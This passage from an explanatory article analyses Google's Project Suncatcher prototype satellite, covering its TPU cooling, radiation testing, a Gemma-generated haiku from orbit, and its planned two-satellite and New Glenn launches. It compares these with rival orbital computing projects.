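Short runs need much less radiator area. At 1 kilowatt, a 15-minute run produces 900 kilojoules of heat, enough to warm 20 kilograms of aluminum by 50°C. The satellite's structure can absorb much of this heat and release it over the rest of the orbit. With one such run per orbit, the heat averages about 150 watts, which half a square meter of radiator could shed.

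The pumped loops differ from the passive cooling that Google preferred in its paper for reliability. A year of operation would give Google some evidence of how reliable the pumps are.

The short runs also limit what the flight can show about cooling. A satellite that sits idle between runs never has to hold a steady temperature at full power, as a working data center would. Google can still compare the measured temperatures with its computer models. If a model correctly predicts how fast the hardware heats up and cools down, its results for a larger radiator become more believable.

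### A haiku over Svalbard

Google spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems. The team powered up the host computers and the trays that hold the TPUs, then ran some early machine-learning tests, EconoTimes reports. During a pass over a ground station, it sent a prompt to Gemma 4, an open model that anyone can download. The prompt asked for a haiku from the viewpoint of a TPU orbiting the Earth. The reply came back while the satellite was over Svalbard:

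"Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

On 30 October, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the result as the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The team then asked for limericks about space and technical reports on the satellite's systems.

The haiku shows that at least one TPU survived the launch and that its memory, host computer, power supply and radio link work together in orbit. A failure in any of these could have prevented a reply. The reply does not show, as Information Age wrote, that large AI data centers in space are viable.

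A haiku is a weak test for silent errors, partly because it takes so little computing. A TPU can generate 12 words in about a second, and at the error rate measured in the proton beam, a one-second answer has roughly a 1-in-3-million chance of a silent error. A poem also has no single right answer, so nobody would have noticed if a flipped bit had changed "silent" to "quiet". To find silent errors, Google has to run calculations whose results it already knows and compare the outputs bit by bit.

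The model was also fairly small, because it had to fit in the 32 gigabytes of memory on the one TPU that was running. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that memory holds at most about 16 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. A model that size would need many TPUs exchanging data, and this satellite does not have enough electrical power to test that.

### What a year in orbit can measure

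Google wants the mission to last a year, and its next tests will examine how the TPUs handle heat and radiation. Slow radiation damage is the easier part to check, because all four chips absorb radiation even when they are off. At 650 kilometers and behind the shielding assumed in the paper, a year's dose would be less than a tenth of the dose that disturbed the memory in the beam test. Any clear damage within the year would therefore be a surprise and a serious problem for the design.

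Silent errors are harder to measure because they occur only while a chip is running. If one TPU ran for 15 to 20 minutes on every orbit, it would have only one or two errors over the year at the rate implied by the beam test. Even if that rate was exactly right, there would be a 12 to 33% chance of seeing none.

Google could improve these odds by choosing when to run the chips. If 90% of the errors occur during the 10% of the time that the satellite spends over the South Atlantic, about seven 20-minute runs a day could cover nearly all the passes. One TPU would then have seven to nine errors in a year, enough to reveal a large mistake in the beam estimate but only enough to measure the error rate to within about a third.

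Heavy ions are the main hazard that the proton beam test did not cover. A year without a burned-out chip would be reassuring, but it would not rule out a failure rate high enough to matter in a fleet. With four chips and no losses, the true rate could still be as high as about 50% per chip per year at the 95% confidence level.

### Two linked satellites in 2027

In November 2025, Beals announced that Google and Planet would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test both the TPUs and the laser links. Quartz (2026) still described the same plan in May 2026. Google has since flown one additional satellite on its own, ahead of that deadline, to test the chips first. It now plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027. The laser test will be on time if they launch early in the year and some months late otherwise.

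The first mission would give Google an early look at how TPUs behave in space. It would run until October 2027, but builders normally settle a satellite's main hardware many months before launch, so only the first few months of data are likely to influence the next two satellites.

De Selding reports in *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* that Planet would build demonstration satellites for 2027 on its new Owl platform, with extended solar arrays. He describes Planet's work as a research and development contract and notes that the company has promoted the project to investors while acknowledging that the technology is years away. The two satellites should generate more power than the first satellite, so the TPUs may be able to run longer. EconoTimes calls the two-satellite mission "potential" and reports that results from the first satellite could inform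 it.

The pair's main task is to show whether two moving spacecraft can find each other with lasers and keep the beams on target. A useful test would need only a modest link. With one commercial 400-gigabit transceiver at each end, TPUs on the two satellites could exchange data at a rate similar to that in a data center. Google could then split a model between the satellites or train one on both, and measure how often interruptions stop the work.

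The distance between the satellites will determine how much Google can learn from the test about the full design. At 100 to 200 meters, the direction to the other satellite changes much faster than on today's long links, and a control error can lead to a collision. If Google keeps the pair many kilometers apart for safety, it will learn about the laser equipment but little about close formation flying.

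Two satellites flying close together could show whether Google predicts drag and sunlight pressure well enough to hold a set distance with little propellant. That test would leave open how 81 satellites would avoid one another after a failure and how traffic would flow through a network with many relays.

### A heavy-lift launch with Blue Origin

The next step after the pair is a launch on a New Glenn rocket, due in 2029, which Beals (2026) announced on 19 November 2026 in *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*. Each satellite on board should match a data-center rack, EconoTimes reported in *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch*.

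A rack of current AI chips draws roughly 100 kilowatts, so these satellites would be far larger than the prototype and over three times as powerful as the Starlink-based example in Google's paper. Based on Turyshev's ratios for the mass and surface area of computing satellites, each would weigh roughly 3.4 to 5.9 tonnes and need about 560 square meters of solar panel and 250 square meters of radiating surface. By weight alone, a New Glenn rocket with a full 45-tonne load could carry 7 to 13 of them. It could carry fewer to a dawn-dusk orbit, and the folded panels might fill the rocket before it reached its weight limit.

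Satellites this large would also have to fly farther apart. An array of 560 square meters that was 7 meters wide would be 80 meters long, too long for satellites that pass within 100 meters of each other. Fewer parallel laser beams fit through a telescope as the distance grows. At 500 meters, a 10-centimeter telescope has room for a 3-by-3 grid of beams carrying about 86 terabits per second in total, still well above the paper's target of 10.

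The 2029 launch could show two things that small prototypes can't: whether a satellite can cool a full rack of TPUs continuously, and how much such a satellite weighs and costs for each kilowatt it delivers to the chips. Weight and cost per kilowatt have the largest effect on the comparison with data centers on Earth. The launch would provide less evidence about long-term launch prices, because the current New Glenn discards its upper stage on every flight.

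The launch date depends on Blue Origin as well as Google. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket has not flown since one exploded on the ground in May 2026, and the company aims to resume flights in January 2027. Google's earliest possible launch is about two years after that, which leaves enough time for several New Glenn flights if repairs go well.

### AI computers already in orbit

The startup Starcloud ran a data-center chip in space before Google did. Its 60-kilogram-class satellite, Starcloud-1, went into orbit on 2 November 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. The H100 ran a version of Gemma about eleven months before Google's satellite launched. Starcloud also used it to train NanoGPT, a small model made for teaching, on the works of Shakespeare.

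Starcloud had already shown that an ordinary data-center processor can work in orbit, using an H100, which has a similar peak speed to Google's Trillium TPU. It had also trained a model there, though one small enough for a laptop. Google's prototype extends the result to a different chip. Neither satellite tests Suncatcher's distinguishing feature, a group of satellites that fly close together and compute as one machine.

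A Chinese project has flown more satellites. On 14 May 2025, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites, the first of a planned 2,800. Each can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, somewhat less than one Trillium chip and probably in a less precise number format. Lasers connect them at up to 100 gigabits per second. The satellites' first purpose is to analyze data collected in space, a task that needs far less communication than training a large model.

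The two research satellites from Beijing described in *AI Infrastructure in Space* are also smaller than Google's design, and heat limited their computing too.

| Project | Status | AI chips per satellite | Power per satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, first 12 satellites | Launched May 2025 | Up to 744 trillion operations/s in total | – |
| Starcloud-1 | Launched November 2025 | 1 Nvidia H100 | 0.35 to 0.7 kW for the chip, depending on its version |
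| Suncatcher prototype | Launched October 2026 | 4 TPUs, one running at a time | Up to 1 kW |
| Example cluster in Google's paper | Design study | Dozens of TPUs, according to NPR | 28 kW |
| Suncatcher satellites on New Glenn | Planned for 2029 | About one rack | Roughly 100 kW, estimated from a typical rack |
| SpaceX's Starmind | Licensed November 2026 | – | 100 kW per tonne of satellite |

### Fleets that exist on paper

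SpaceX is the furthest along in licensing, as the FCC has approved all one million of its data-center satellites. It also has rockets and a factory that already mass-produces Starlink satellites. But the license gives it until November 2033 to launch the first data-center satellite, so the approval is little indication of when a working system will exist. SpaceX also plans on 100 kilowatts per tonne, three to six times what Turyshev expects for a computing satellite.

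Blue Origin, Google's launch partner, has applied for a satellite fleet of its own, which makes it a potential competitor. SpaceX, which launched the prototype, is in the same position. Buying from both gives Google some protection if either company raises its prices or gives priority to its own satellites. Starcloud has also applied for a large fleet but, like Google, has to buy its launches.

In November 2025, a Chinese group backed by the city of Beijing announced a three-stage plan, running to 2035, to build a data center in orbit. It would draw more than one gigawatt and fly in a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers. A gigawatt is about a million times the power of Google's prototype, and the group would need roughly 10,000 satellites even if each carried a full 100-kilowatt rack.
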